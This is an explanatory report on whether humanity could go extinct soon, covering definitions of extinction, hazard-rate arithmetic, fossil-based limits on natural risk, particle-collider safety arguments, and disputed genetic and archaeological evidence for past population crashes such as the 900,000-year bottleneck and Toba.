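# Could Humanity End Soon? Near-Term Extinction, Technological Transformation and the Resilience of the Species

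## Two ways a species can end, and what near term means

Humanity is extinct when no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains. Bostrom (2009) pointed out in *The Future of Humanity* that this could happen in two ways. Humans could die out, as the dodo did, or they could change, through evolution or their own technology, into one or more forms of life so unlike present people that they no longer count as *Homo sapiens*. The second ending might not kill anybody, although most talk of extinction is about death on an enormous scale.

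The idea that humans could go extinct is fairly new, at least in the West. Torres (2025), in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, traces the earlier confidence that they could not to two beliefs. One was the Great Chain of Being, a complete hierarchy of species, none of which a perfect God would allow to disappear. The other was the Christian teaching that God's plan ruled out human extinction. The naturalist Georges Cuvier and others discredited the first belief in the early 1800s, and Christianity began to lose influence among the educated classes soon after. Nuclear weapons, engineered disease and the prospect of superintelligent machines have since shifted attention from natural disasters to human inventions. The question now is whether technology could end the species, by either route, within decades or a few centuries. That would be very early, since a typical mammal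 species lasts one to two million years, according to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*.

### Dying out and transformation

Dying out means that the last humans die, whether or not anything they built carries on. Bostrom describes this ending more narrowly, as one "without any meaningful replacement or continuation", which makes it unclear whether it includes a world where machines kill everyone and then keep running. This report counts that case as dying out because all the humans are dead.

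Humanity could also die out without violence or a disaster that reaches every person. According to ÓhÉigeartaigh's *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, a catastrophe would have to remove virtually all humans across the wide range of environments they live in and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. People would also have to fail to learn about the threat and respond to it. A disease that made nearly everyone infertile could meet those conditions without shortening anyone's life.

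Transformation means that people's descendants have changed so much that they no longer count as *Homo sapiens*. One biological test is interbreeding. Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, quotes a 2013 paper in which Bostrom applies this test to descendants who have evolved or modified themselves, and adds that such a change "need not be in any sense a catastrophe". If the change came through slow evolution, nobody could name the generation in which *Homo sapiens* ended, because children always belong to the same species as their parents. Deliberate redesign might make the boundary clearer.

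Transformation might also leave some people unchanged. If some families altered their children and others refused, *Homo sapiens* would continue to live alongside posthumans. Torres thinks the species would probably not survive in a world run by its posthuman successors. If so, a transformation that began with a minority would end with everyone else dying or having no children, and the two endings would be harder to tell apart.

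*Every Day Feels Like a Funeral* (Torres, 2026) also distinguishes kinds of extinction by what, if anything, comes afterwards. In *terminal extinction* the species disappears entirely and forever, and in *final extinction* it does so without leaving any worthy successors. In *demographic extinction* humans vanish but may return, as the Greek philosopher Xenophanes thought they would with each turn of a cosmic cycle. A plague that killed everyone and left nothing behind would be both terminal and final. A complete transformation would be terminal only, provided the new species counted as worthy. The case of the surviving machines also depends on whether the successors count as worthy, and philosophers disagree about whether machines would be a continuation of humanity. Torres used the terms differently in an earlier discussion at Daily Nous, *What Do Philosophers Think About Human Extinction?*,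 where "terminal" implied that humans leave no successors and the change of *Homo sapiens* into a new posthuman species was called "phyletic extinction".

This distinction matters because two people can both say they oppose human extinction even though one wants to keep the present species and the other would be content, or even pleased, to see something better replace it.

### The posthuman condition

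Torres uses "posthuman" for a new kind of being. Bostrom's *posthuman condition* is a state of the world, one in which basic facts of human life have changed radically. At least one of the following has to hold:

- The population exceeds one trillion persons.
- Life expectancy exceeds 500 years.
- A large fraction of people have cognitive capacities more than two standard deviations above the current human maximum.
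- Most people have near-complete control over what their senses take in, most of the time.
- Psychological suffering has become rare.
- Some other change has happened that is as large or as deep as any of these.

Bostrom concedes that the list is vague and arbitrary. No item on it mentions the species, and he notes that the definition does not require any direct modification of human nature. So a forecast that the human condition will change beyond recognition does not by itself imply extinction. For example, a person who kept the death rate of a 20-year-old for life would, on Bostrom's figure, live about a thousand years on average. A treatment that did this for everyone would raise life expectancy well past the 500-year mark, but every patient would still be a member of *Homo sapiens*. Conversely, a population could drift over hundreds of thousands of years into a new species while living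 lives as short and as troubled as before.

Bostrom does expect something of the kind eventually, if humans don't die out first. He starts from what he calls the Technological Completion Conjecture, which is that unless research effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. Alternatively, civilisation might level off permanently a little above its present state, or it might repeatedly collapse and recover. Either would keep it within a narrow band of development, which he thinks is less likely the longer the period considered.

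The conjecture is open to doubt, because some possible technologies may be too hard to build however long people try, and people don't have to use every capability they have. Even if it is sound, it doesn't imply a date. Bostrom himself separates the claim that a posthuman condition will arrive suddenly from the claim that it will arrive soon.

### Collapse, extinction and existential catastrophe

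Civilisational collapse is the worldwide breakdown of states, trade and industry, with some people surviving. An all-out nuclear war between Russia and the United States might cause it, but Bostrom thinks such a war would be unlikely to end the species. He also imagines a pandemic that kills every person it infects. If some groups quarantined themselves beforehand, humanity could survive even if 95 percent of people died.

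Five percent of today's eight billion people is 400 million, about twice Bostrom's figure for the whole world in the year 1. A disaster that killed 99.9 percent would leave eight million, still more than the roughly five million hunter-gatherers alive 10,000 years ago. Eight million scattered survivors of an industrial society might not know how to live as those hunter-gatherers did, but the gap between killing nearly everyone and killing everyone is still much larger than it looks in percentages.

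Biologists consider a species extinct when all its individuals have died, which is the definition in *extinction*, a glossary entry from IPBES, the intergovernmental body on biodiversity. The entry has a separate label, "functionally extinct", for populations too small to matter in their surroundings. Finneron-Burns, by contrast, imagines one man and one woman who can keep themselves alive but cannot rebuild the population, and concludes that humanity is already over. That is a reasonable view of what people value in humanity. Under the IPBES definition, however, the species in her example still exists, though probably not for long.

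The philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of humanity and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Although most people see the largest difference between peace and the first war, Parfit saw it between the two wars, because only the death of everyone rules out all the people who might have lived later. Torres responds by separating *going extinct*, with its suffering and its lives cut short, from *being extinct*, the state that follows. People who think that nobody is harmed by never having existed will find nothing bad in the state itself.

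Parfit's concern for the future lies behind the wider term "existential catastrophe", which means extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) gives the example of an oppressive regime that uses advanced technology to take permanent control of the world, so that most future people live in misery. Humanity need not go extinct for this to happen. Greaves and Bostrom also both make an exception for some extinctions. If *Homo sapiens* gave way to successors who kept what was valuable in human life, neither would have to call it a catastrophe.

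Collapse can fall on either side of this line, depending on whether civilisation recovers. Recovery would make the collapse a setback, but a civilisation that never recovers has lost most of its potential, and Greaves lists this among her examples. Bostrom finds it hard to think of a plausible collapse that people survive but can never rebuild from.

Whether extinction has happened is a question of fact about who is alive, but identifying an existential catastrophe requires a judgment about what makes a future worth having, and often knowledge of events still to come. The subjects of Greaves's regime, for example, could never be sure that it would last. An estimate of existential risk is therefore not an estimate of extinction risk, although writers often use the two terms interchangeably. ÓhÉigeartaigh does so after setting aside the existential risks that don't involve extinction.

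### Near term, and how yearly risks add up

*Homo sapiens* will end at some point because, as Greaves remarks, humanity could not outlive the heat death of the universe. Asking whether humanity will end is therefore meaningful only if we specify a date. In this report, "near term" means by 2100 unless otherwise stated.

The 74 years until 2100 are very short compared with the history of the species. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) cites anatomically modern fossils from Ethiopia that are about 195,000 years old, and one from Morocco, with a possibly more primitive braincase, that is about 315,000 years old. Farming began roughly 10,000 years ago, industrialisation about 250 years ago and electronic computing about 80 years ago, so computers have existed for only slightly longer than the time left until 2100. If the species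 is 300,000 years old, farming has existed for the last 3 percent of that time and industry for less than a tenth of 1 percent.

To compare risks over such different spans, researchers use a *hazard rate*: the chance that extinction happens in a given year, if it has not happened before. Call it r. The chance of getting through one year is then 1 − r. The chance of getting through n years in a row, if r stays the same, is (1 − r) multiplied by itself n times, so the chance of extinction at some point within those n years is

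1 − (1 − r)^n.

Suppose the yearly risk of extinction, r, is one in a thousand, a figure chosen for easy arithmetic and not as an estimate. The chance of surviving the 74 years to 2100 is then 0.999^74, or about 0.929, which leaves a risk of extinction of about 7.1 percent. At the same yearly risk, humanity's chance of surviving 10,000 years, about as long as people have farmed, is about one in 22,000.

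Snyder-Beattie and colleagues write the rule in continuous form, as 1 − e^(−μt), where μ is the extinction rate and t is the time. When the yearly risk is small, this gives almost the same answer as the discrete form. They assume a constant rate because it closely approximates the record for many groups of organisms, and they show that replacing μ with its average over the period accounts for a changing rate.

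Whether the rate is constant matters little by 2100 but a great deal in the long run. If the yearly risk again starts at one in a thousand but shrinks by 1 percent of its value each year, the total risk by 2100 is about 5.1 percent, not far from the earlier 7.1 percent, but it never rises above roughly 9.5 percent. Bostrom gives reasons why the rate might fall after a dangerous century or two. Self-sustaining settlements in space would spread the risk, superintelligent machines might plan better than people do, and any invention that was going to destroy humanity would already have done so. He grants that building superintelligence would pose grave risks, so the rate could rise before it falls.

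A hazard rate suits dying out better than transformation, because extinction by death is complete on a particular day, while a change spread over many generations doesn't occur in any single year. People might also slow, stop or reverse a transformation while it is under way.

The two endings also call for largely different evidence. Fossils, traces of old population crashes and records of famine and plague are evidence about dying out, mainly from causes that earlier people also faced. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues limit their result on natural extinction to hazards that have stayed constant or fallen, and offer no such assurance about nuclear or biological war. For new weapons there are models of the damage and studies of how small groups cope, and ÓhÉigeartaigh warns of deep uncertainty about events that have never happened. Past disasters are little help in assessing transformation. The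 useful evidence for that is the measured speed of human evolution and of progress in genetic engineering, brain emulation (a computer model of a particular brain, detailed enough to behave as that brain does) and machine intelligence. Progress in machine intelligence is also relevant to dying out, since such machines might replace people without changing them first. General arguments from humanity's place in history could at most indicate when the end is likely to come, not which kind it would be. Expert forecasts apply only to the ending described in the survey question, so a reader needs the wording as well as the number.

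## The fossil record and the odds of natural extinction

*Homo sapiens* has never gone extinct, so researchers cannot measure its extinction risk directly. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues instead ask how high the yearly risk from all natural causes together could have been without making humanity's survival so far extremely unlikely. This approach includes dangers that nobody has discovered yet, which would be missed by adding up the odds of known ones such as asteroids and volcanoes.

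### What survival rules out

Suppose that humans have existed for 200,000 years, a cautious estimate from the fossils, and that the risk of extinction has been constant. With μ again as the extinction rate, the chance of lasting t years is e^(−μt). At a yearly risk of 1 in 14,000, μt is 200,000 ÷ 14,000, or about 14.3, and e^−14.3 is about 6 in 10 million, so humans would almost certainly have died out already. At 1 in 87,000, μt is about 2.3 and the chance of surviving this long is 10 percent, which is unlikely but not absurd. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues are therefore nearly certain that the natural risk is below 1 in 14,000 a year, and modestly confident that it is below 1 in 87,000.

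A longer record lowers both ceilings in proportion:

| Start of the record | Years survived | Yearly risk that gives a 10 percent chance of surviving | Yearly risk that gives a one-in-a-million chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens*, Ethiopian fossils | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| *Homo sapiens*, Moroccan fossil | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 256,000 | 1 in 42,000 |
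| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

These figures are upper limits on the natural risk, not estimates of it. A natural risk of zero would fit the record best. The 10 percent is the chance that humanity would have survived this long if the risk were that high, not the chance that the risk is that high. The method also doesn't predict how much longer humanity will last, whereas Gott's rule tries to predict how long something will last from its age. Over the 74 years to 2100, a yearly risk of 1 in 14,000 adds up to about 0.5 percent, 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 1,200, and 1 in 870,000 to about 1 in 12,000.

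The figure for the genus needs the most caution. A genus can lose several species and carry on, as *Homo* did, so its survival is weaker evidence about any one species. Every living species also has an unbroken line of ancestors going back to the beginning of life, and counting that whole span would make extinction seem very unlikely for any of them. Counting back two million years makes sense only if early *Homo* faced much the same dangers as *Homo sapiens*.

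### Survivorship bias

Only a surviving species can look back on its record, so if science takes a very long time to develop, anyone who does this calculation will belong to a species with a long past, however dangerous the world is.

To test how much this bias matters, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues suppose that a species becomes able to study its own past at a random time, and they count only species that do so before dying out. In their simplest model, the chance of gaining this ability is small and the same every year. The bias is greatest as this chance approaches zero, when the formula e^(−μt) becomes (1 + μt)e^(−μt). The 10 percent ceiling then rises from 1 in 87,000 to roughly 1 in 50,000, and the one-in-a-million ceiling rises from 1 in 14,000 to 1 in 12,000.

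The change is small because, in a very dangerous world, the few species that survived long enough to develop science would have developed it early. Suppose science takes a million years to develop on average, but the risk of extinction is one in a thousand each year. The typical species that develops science will have existed for only about 1,000 years by then, whereas humans have existed for at least 200,000.

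This reasoning fails if science cannot come early. If science always takes 195,000 years to develop, a 200,000-year record contains only 5,000 years of evidence. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find such a fixed delay implausible. At a yearly extinction risk of 1 in 10,000, a species has about one chance in 500 million of lasting 200,000 years. They see no reason to allow for such luck while ruling out an unusually early start to science. They also point to art and advanced tools in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

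Farming began independently in several regions within a few thousand years of the end of the last ice age, so the climate may have delayed it everywhere until about the same date. If it did, humanity's own survival record is weaker evidence than the simple model implies. The extinctions of other species are a useful check because they depend little on whether humans survived to observe them.

### Other species and known hazards

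Biologists measure background extinction, the normal loss of species without human interference, in extinctions per million species-years. At a rate of 1, a species has about a one-in-a-million chance of going extinct each year. Fossil estimates for mammals go as high as 1.8, though one for the past 66 million years is 0.4. Estimates from family trees reconstructed from DNA are lower, but biologists dispute whether such trees can reveal extinction rates at all. *Estimating the normal background rate of species extinction* (De Vos, Joppa and colleagues, 2015) combined several kinds of evidence on plants and animals and concluded that the typical rate may be closer to 0.1 than to the earlier benchmark of 1.

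On the same scale, the 1 in 87,000 ceiling is about 11.5, so all these rates are below it. The highest mammal figure exceeds the tighter ceiling from the genus *Homo*, which is about 1.2. A lineage facing that mammal rate would have had only a 3 percent chance of lasting two million years. Either humanity's ancestors were safer than that estimate implies for a typical mammal, or they were somewhat lucky. *Homo sapiens* has a large population, a wide range and a varied diet, which protect a species, although large bodies and long generations are sometimes associated with higher risk.

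Humanity's closest relatives seem to have died out sooner than typical mammal species. The median lifespan of species in the hominins, the group that includes humans and their extinct relatives, is about 620,000 years, or 970,000 after a correction for gaps in the fossil record. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years and *Homo habilis* about 700,000.

Nobody knows why most of the other hominin species died out. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think that our own lineage probably drove some of them to extinction, and cite a 2008 paper by Banks that attributes the end of the Neanderthals to competitive exclusion, in which one species takes over the resources that another needs. Neanderthals also interbred with *Homo sapiens*, and many people alive today carry some of their DNA, so they were partly absorbed into our species. No other human species is left to compete with us, unless people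 create one. If competition did wipe out other hominins, the short time those species survived overstates the risk from asteroids, climate and other natural hazards.

Most known natural hazards are too rare to approach the ceilings. An asteroid at least 1 km across hits Earth about every 500,000 years, and one at least 5 km across about every 6 million. ÓhÉigeartaigh writes that astronomers have traced the paths of 95 percent of asteroids wider than 1 km, and cites odds of 1 in 120,000 that one of that size will strike in the coming century. Flood basalts, the vast lava flows that geologists link to several mass extinctions, occur about every 20 to 30 million years.

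One recent estimate is that volcanic eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of material happen once every 17,000 years. At that rate, our species has survived about a dozen of them, including Toba. Eruptions this frequent would break the 1 in 87,000 ceiling if each of them killed everyone.

Mass extinctions offer a rougher check on the natural risk that doesn't depend on knowing their causes. The fossil record of the past 541 million years contains five major ones and 13 lesser ones. Even if all 18 would have killed every human, such events happened only about once every 30 million years. The natural risk is therefore probably well below the upper limit we can infer from humanity's survival alone.

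### Old hazards in a modern society

ÓhÉigeartaigh reports Baum's (2023) caution that the survival estimate ignores how long-standing natural hazards interact with the weaknesses of modern civilisation. A solar storm that wrecks power grids today would not have harmed people who had none. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues themselves mention that a government could mistake a small asteroid for a nuclear attack, and that air travel could spread a disease that would once have died out with a local population.

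The objection is entirely right about collapse. Cities and states are at most a few thousand years old and worldwide supply chains are far younger, so 200,000 years of survival by foragers is no evidence that these systems would withstand a large eruption. The objection is weaker for extinction, because the failure of grids and trade would also have to kill the people who depend on them least. Modern conditions have also lowered some risks. Early humans lived mostly in Africa, so a disaster confined to one continent could have killed a much larger share of them than it could today.

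Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also use the record to show that if natural disease has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending humanity each year, modern conditions must have multiplied the risk by at least 14, using the loosest ceiling on natural risk, or 870, using the tightest. The estimate could still be right, but nearly all of the danger would then come from modern conditions.

A wholly new technology has no natural baseline rate to multiply. People have lived with nuclear weapons for 81 years, but by the same survival formula, a yearly extinction risk as high as 1 in 35 would still have left a 10 percent chance of surviving this long. A weapon that nobody has built yet has no such record. Past survival also did not protect the species that disappeared after humans arrived. De Vos and colleagues calculate that current extinction rates are about 1,000 times the background rate, largely because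 of humans.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think that man-made risks probably exceed natural ones, but they admit that this claim is much more speculative than their ceiling on natural risk. They illustrate it with President Kennedy's remark that the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis were "somewhere between one out of three and even". If one nuclear war in a thousand ended in extinction, the risk that year would have been at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times their loosest ceiling on natural risk. The comparison depends entirely on the assumed one-in-a-thousand chance.

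### Particle colliders and cosmic rays

Particle colliders are an exception, a new technology for which a natural record does exist. These machines smash particles together at nearly the speed of light, and critics have suggested three ways in which that could destroy the Earth:

- A collision might create a tiny black hole that grows by swallowing the planet.
- It might create a *strangelet*, a hypothetical lump of matter that converts ordinary nuclei into more of itself.
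- It might set off *vacuum decay*, in which empty space drops to a lower-energy state and the change spreads outwards at the speed of light.

Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have for billions of years been causing collisions like those in the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, the European physics laboratory. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) estimates that more than 3 × 10^22 cosmic rays with at least the equivalent energy have struck the Earth. That is enough for about 100,000 complete LHC programmes as planned. Across the visible universe, cosmic rays have caused enough such collisions for about 10^31 programmes.

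The comparison works best for vacuum decay, because it would not matter where the collision took place. In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues examined an earlier machine, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven. They expected it to produce about 2 × 10^11 collisions, compared with some 10^47 similar natural ones close enough for their effects to have reached us. Dividing the first number by the second gives an upper bound of 2 × 10^−36 on the chance that the machine would trigger vacuum decay.

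A black hole or strangelet created when a cosmic ray hits a stationary target would fly on at high speed and might pass straight through the Earth, while a collider can create objects slow enough to stay. Ellis and colleagues therefore rely on white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop a fast black hole. If cosmic rays made dangerous black holes, those stars would not have lasted as long as they have. For strangelets, Jaffe and colleagues cite the survival of the Moon, which has no atmosphere to shield it, but they concede that sufficiently odd assumptions about strangelets would make this evidence irrelevant, and they rely mainly on theory.

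The bounds they derive from the Moon on the risk of a strangelet disaster during the collider's ten-year run range from 2 × 10^−11 to 10^−5, depending on the assumptions. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz obtained a bound of 2 × 10^−8 from the rate at which stars explode. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, objects that such numbers are not small when everyone's life is at stake. For the six billion people then alive, a risk of 2 × 10^−8 amounts to 120 expected deaths and one of 10^−5 to 60,000. Nobody would have approved an experiment that was certain to kill 120 people. Working from British limits on the risk from radioactive waste, Kent argues that an acceptable risk would have to be far below 10^−15 a year, even before counting future generations.

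Kent accepts that the true risk is zero if current physics is right, and he does not claim that the collider was dangerous. He argues that these figures, which are upper bounds, are not reassuring by themselves. The bounds also rest on a lenient standard. If the risk equalled the bounds derived from the Moon's survival, the Moon would still have had a 37 percent chance of surviving. By the 10 percent standard applied to human survival above, those bounds would be more than twice as high. Jaffe and colleagues first called some of their bounds comfortable, but removed the word after Kent criticised it.

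*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) also points out that a very small calculated risk holds only if the calculation is sound. Suppose a report puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that its argument is flawed and, if it is, a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster. The overall risk is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. The calculation by Dar and his co-authors has about 30 steps, and an error rate of only one in 10,000 per step would give it a 0.3 percent chance of containing a mistake. Independent arguments reduce this problem, and the LHC's defenders have several. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano, one of the LHC reviewers, mentioned odds of less than 10^−40 in a talk, but it would still be unwise to take that figure literally.

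Survivorship bias is also harder to dismiss for vacuum decay, since nobody could observe it elsewhere and survive. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, tried to avoid the bias by using the date of the Earth's formation, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If cosmic catastrophes were frequent, they argued, most observers would live on planets that formed earlier. They concluded that such catastrophes strike a given planet less than once in a billion years, and that the risk from colliders is below 10^−12 a year. Kent's *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* replies that the date a planet formed gives no information about disasters that can strike only afterward. This objection does not seem to apply to vacuum decay, because a planet could never form in a region that had already decayed. But Kent also disputes the collider estimate, which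 assumes that nature would trigger such disasters at least 1,000 times as often as colliders would. He argues that the most cautious assumptions support a factor of only ten.

Cosmic rays already produce more energetic collisions than a proposed successor to the LHC would. *Modelling electroweak interactions at lepton colliders* (2026) describes that machine as reaching 80 to 90 trillion electronvolts, about six times the LHC's design energy. The most energetic cosmic rays produce collisions of roughly 430 trillion. But the natural record does not cover every kind of collision. Strumia (2023), in *Triggering Higgs vacuum decay*, calculates that if our vacuum is unstable, starting its decay would take about 1,000 overlapping Higgs bosons, which a collision between two particles is extraordinarily unlikely to produce. A machine that brought many particles together at once might produce them,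 and Strumia finds that cosmic rays have never collided in that way, but such a machine would need about 100,000 times the energy of the proposed collider.

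## Earlier population crashes in genes and archaeology

We can't tell from humanity's long survival how close it came to dying out. A species that once fell to a thousand individuals and recovered would be as old today as one that was never in danger. Researchers have looked for such crashes in the DNA of living people and in the remains of ancient settlements. Two supposed near-extinctions have become famous, but the evidence for both is weak. One is dated to about 900,000 years ago, and the other is said to have followed the eruption of Toba, an Indonesian volcano, about 74,000 years ago.

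### Estimating past populations from DNA

People inherit two copies of almost every stretch of DNA, one from each parent. Both copies of a stretch descend from a single copy in some distant ancestor, and geneticists call the meeting of the two lines *coalescence*. Both lines have picked up mutations since that ancestor, so the number of differences between the copies gives a rough date for it. Parents shuffle their own two copies when they make eggs or sperm, so neighbouring stretches can have different ancestors, and one person's genome provides many dates.

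Lines of descent traced back in time meet sooner in a small population. An idealised population has N breeding individuals, random mating, a constant size and no natural selection. It contains 2N copies of each stretch of DNA, so two lines have a 1 in 2N chance of meeting in any generation and take 2N generations to meet on average. If N is 10,000 and a generation is 25 years, that is about 500,000 years. When an unusually large share of the shared ancestors date from one period, the population was probably small then. *Not Just Ne Ne-More* (Peede, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) describes how a popular method called PSMC dates the shared ancestors along one person's genome and converts the rate at which lines meet in each period into a population size.

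That size is an effective population size, meaning the size of an idealised population with the same rate of coalescence. It is usually well below the head count because children and the elderly don't breed, and some adults have many more children than others. For example, a group with 100 breeding men and 900 breeding women has an effective size of 360 under the standard formula, 4 × men × women ÷ (men + women).

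### The disputed bottleneck 900,000 years ago

Geneticists suspected an ancient population decline before the recent controversy. *Divergence, demography and gene loss along the human lineage* (2010) estimated that the effective size of the ancestral population fell from 100,000 to 10,000 about 980,000 years ago. In *Genomic inference of a severe human bottleneck during the Early to Middle Pleistocene transition*, Hu, Hao and colleagues (2023) inferred a far more drastic decline from the genomes of 3,154 living people. They estimated that the ancestral population fell to about 1,280 breeding individuals around 930,000 years ago and stayed at that level for 117,000 years. According to The New York Times (2023), the researchers put the initial loss at 98.7 percent and attributed it to a change in the climate.

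Their method, FitCoal, starts from a tally of how many mutations appear once in the sample, how many twice, and so on, which geneticists call the site frequency spectrum. Any proposed population history implies an expected spectrum, and FitCoal searches for the history whose spectrum best fits the real one. A bottleneck this deep and long should have a large effect. Assuming 24 years per generation, two lines of descent traced back into it would have about an 85 percent chance of meeting in a common ancestor within it, compared with 22 percent over the same period in a population with an effective size of 10,000.

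However, very different histories can produce almost the same spectrum. In *A previously reported bottleneck in human ancestry 900 kya is likely a statistical artifact*, Deng, Nielsen and Song (2024) used another program, mushi, to look for a history without sudden large changes that would match the spectrum of the proposed bottleneck. They found one with only a mild decline, simulated genomes from it and tested three methods on it. Relate and MSMC2 recovered roughly the right history. FitCoal inferred a sharp crash that was not in that history, even though Deng and colleagues had given it the exact expected spectrum to remove any effect of chance. They also criticised Hu and colleagues for giving no measure of statistical uncertainty. In *Insufficient Evidence for a Severe Bottleneck in Humans* (2025), Cousins and Durvasula found that the bottleneck model fits the data worse than a model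 without one.

Another objection is that the crash does not show up equally in all populations. Hu and colleagues found a direct signal in 10 African populations but only a weak one in 40 others, according to Popular Archaeology's *Genomic model suggests population decline in human ancestors*. Deng and colleagues point out that non-Africans separated from their closest African relatives less than 100,000 years ago, so everyone's ancestors should show the same crash. A later bottleneck might partly hide the crash in non-Africans. Only a small group of *Homo sapiens* left Africa, according to the Natural History Museum's *Human ancestors may have almost died out after ancient population crash*, and many non-African lines of descent meet at a common ancestor in that group rather than in the earlier period.

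In July 2026, members of the FitCoal team answered their critics in *Severe bottleneck of ancient Homo populations* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which compared FitCoal and mushi with the average of ten billion simulations. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Ancient Bottleneck of Homo Populations Shown by High-precision Computation and Fossil Evidence* (2026) reports that FitCoal matched this benchmark in 194 of 215 categories and was off by at most one generation in the rest, while mushi's errors were about a hundred times larger. When the team simulated genomes with a bottleneck, FitCoal detected it but mushi did not. The team also reports no significant difference between the bottlenecks inferred for Africans and non-Africans.

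The reply bears on the criticism because Deng and colleagues used mushi to find their gentler history. If mushi computed that history's spectrum inaccurately, the two histories may be easier to tell apart than they thought. But detecting a bottleneck built into simulated data doesn't rule out false positives, and calculating each spectrum very accurately doesn't guarantee that only one history fits. Deng and colleagues also note that other methods had failed to find the crash. The dispute is still open, but the bottleneck is too doubtful to count as a known near-extinction.

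Fossils do little to settle the debate because so few survive from the period. Zhou and colleagues regard a gap in the African fossil record as support for the crash. But Ashton and Stringer had argued in *Did our ancestors nearly die out?*, a commentary that *Science* published alongside the original study in 2023, that humans seem to have been widespread inside and outside Africa at the time, so whatever caused a bottleneck had only limited or brief effects on other human populations. Li, who led the FitCoal work, suggested to reporters that the groups in Europe and Asia may not have been our ancestors (Taipei Times, 2023). That would reconcile the fossils with the genetics, but it would mean that the crash didn't threaten all humans then alive.

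Population structure raises the same possibility, because PSMC assumes that everyone belongs to one randomly mating population. A population that divides and later reunites can produce the same pattern of coalescence as one that changes in size. In *A structured coalescent model reveals deep ancestral structure shared by all modern humans*, Cousins, Scally and Durbin (2025) tried to distinguish the two explanations by using how the dates of common ancestors change from one stretch of DNA to the next. They analysed one genome from each of 26 populations, and a divided ancestry fitted every genome better. In their model, two groups separated about 1.5 million years ago and mixed again about 300,000 years ago, with one contributing about 80 percent of later ancestry and the other 20 percent.

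The larger contributor went through a severe bottleneck just after the split, and the team's model fit the data less well without it. They suggest that this group may have begun as a small number of migrants. The other group had an effective size of about 39,000. A population started by a few founders can show a deep genetic bottleneck without many people having died, so a low effective size isn't by itself evidence of a disaster.

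If Hu and colleagues are right, a population of about 1,280 breeding individuals survived for some 4,900 generations. That would point to fragility, but it would also be remarkable evidence that small populations can last. It would still be only one successful case, and subject to survivorship bias.

### Toba

Toba's eruption was probably the largest that humans have witnessed. In the early 1990s, the geologists Michael Rampino and Stephen Self argued that its sulphur could have blocked enough sunlight to cause a volcanic winter. In 1998, the anthropologist Stanley Ambrose linked this to genetic signs of a small ancestral population. He proposed that about six years of volcanic winter, followed by a thousand years of severe cold, left perhaps fewer than 10,000 people alive in scattered refuges.

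The genetic part of this argument was never strong, because the departure of a small group from Africa would also have reduced the diversity of its descendants. A crash that hit all of humanity should have affected Africans too. *Khoisan hunter-gatherers have been the largest population throughout most of modern-human demographic history* (2014) used PSMC to estimate how far effective population size fell between about 120,000 and 30,000 years ago. The estimated lows were 9 percent of the earlier peak for Europeans, 8 percent for Asians, 31 percent for the Yoruba of West Africa and 74 percent for the Khoisan of southern Africa.

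These numbers don't rule out a short disaster. If the effective size fell to 1,000 for 20 generations, only about 1 percent of pairs of ancestral lines would meet in a common ancestor during that time, and the effect on living people's DNA would be tiny. Most people could have died after Toba without geneticists being able to tell, if the population recovered within a few centuries. The better test is whether people were still living in the same places afterwards.

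The Toba eruption scattered microscopic glass shards over thousands of kilometres. Archaeologists can match the shards chemically to the eruption and look for changes immediately above them. Smith and colleagues (2018), in *Humans thrived in South Africa through the Toba eruption about 74,000 years ago*, found shards at Pinnacle Point, a rock shelter on the South African coast, and at a nearby open-air site. People stayed at Pinnacle Point through the eruption and used the shelter more intensively afterwards. The coast had plentiful shellfish and edible plants, so it may have been an unusually good place to survive.

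Kappelman and colleagues (2024) found shards at Shinfa-Metema 1, a site in the lowlands of north-west Ethiopia, where life was probably harder. Conditions became drier around the time of the eruption, and the inhabitants ate more fish. Kappelman and colleagues think shrinking rivers left fish trapped in pools, where they were easy to catch. The inhabitants were exposed to the drought, but they knew how to find food during dry seasons and could use those skills when the dry season grew longer.

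Climate records from East Africa are also evidence against a long volcanic winter. Lane and colleagues (2013) located Toba's ash in mud from the bottom of Lake Malawi and found no sign of major cooling in the layers around it. *Sub-annual resolution evidence for limited impact of the 74-ka Toba eruption on eastern African climate* (2026) uses a finer record, which can separate seasons. It indicates modest cooling and an acute drought of less than two years, during a longer cooling and drying trend that had other causes. Such a drought could have killed many people locally, but it is a much smaller event than Ambrose's thousand years of cold.

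East Africa is far from Toba, in Sumatra, and conditions may have been worse elsewhere. *Human occupation of northern India spans the Toba super-eruption ~74,000 years ago* (Clarkson, Harris and colleagues, 2020) examines stone tools from Dhaba, which is much closer to the volcano. The tools show no break at the time of the eruption, although without human bones nobody can be certain who made them.

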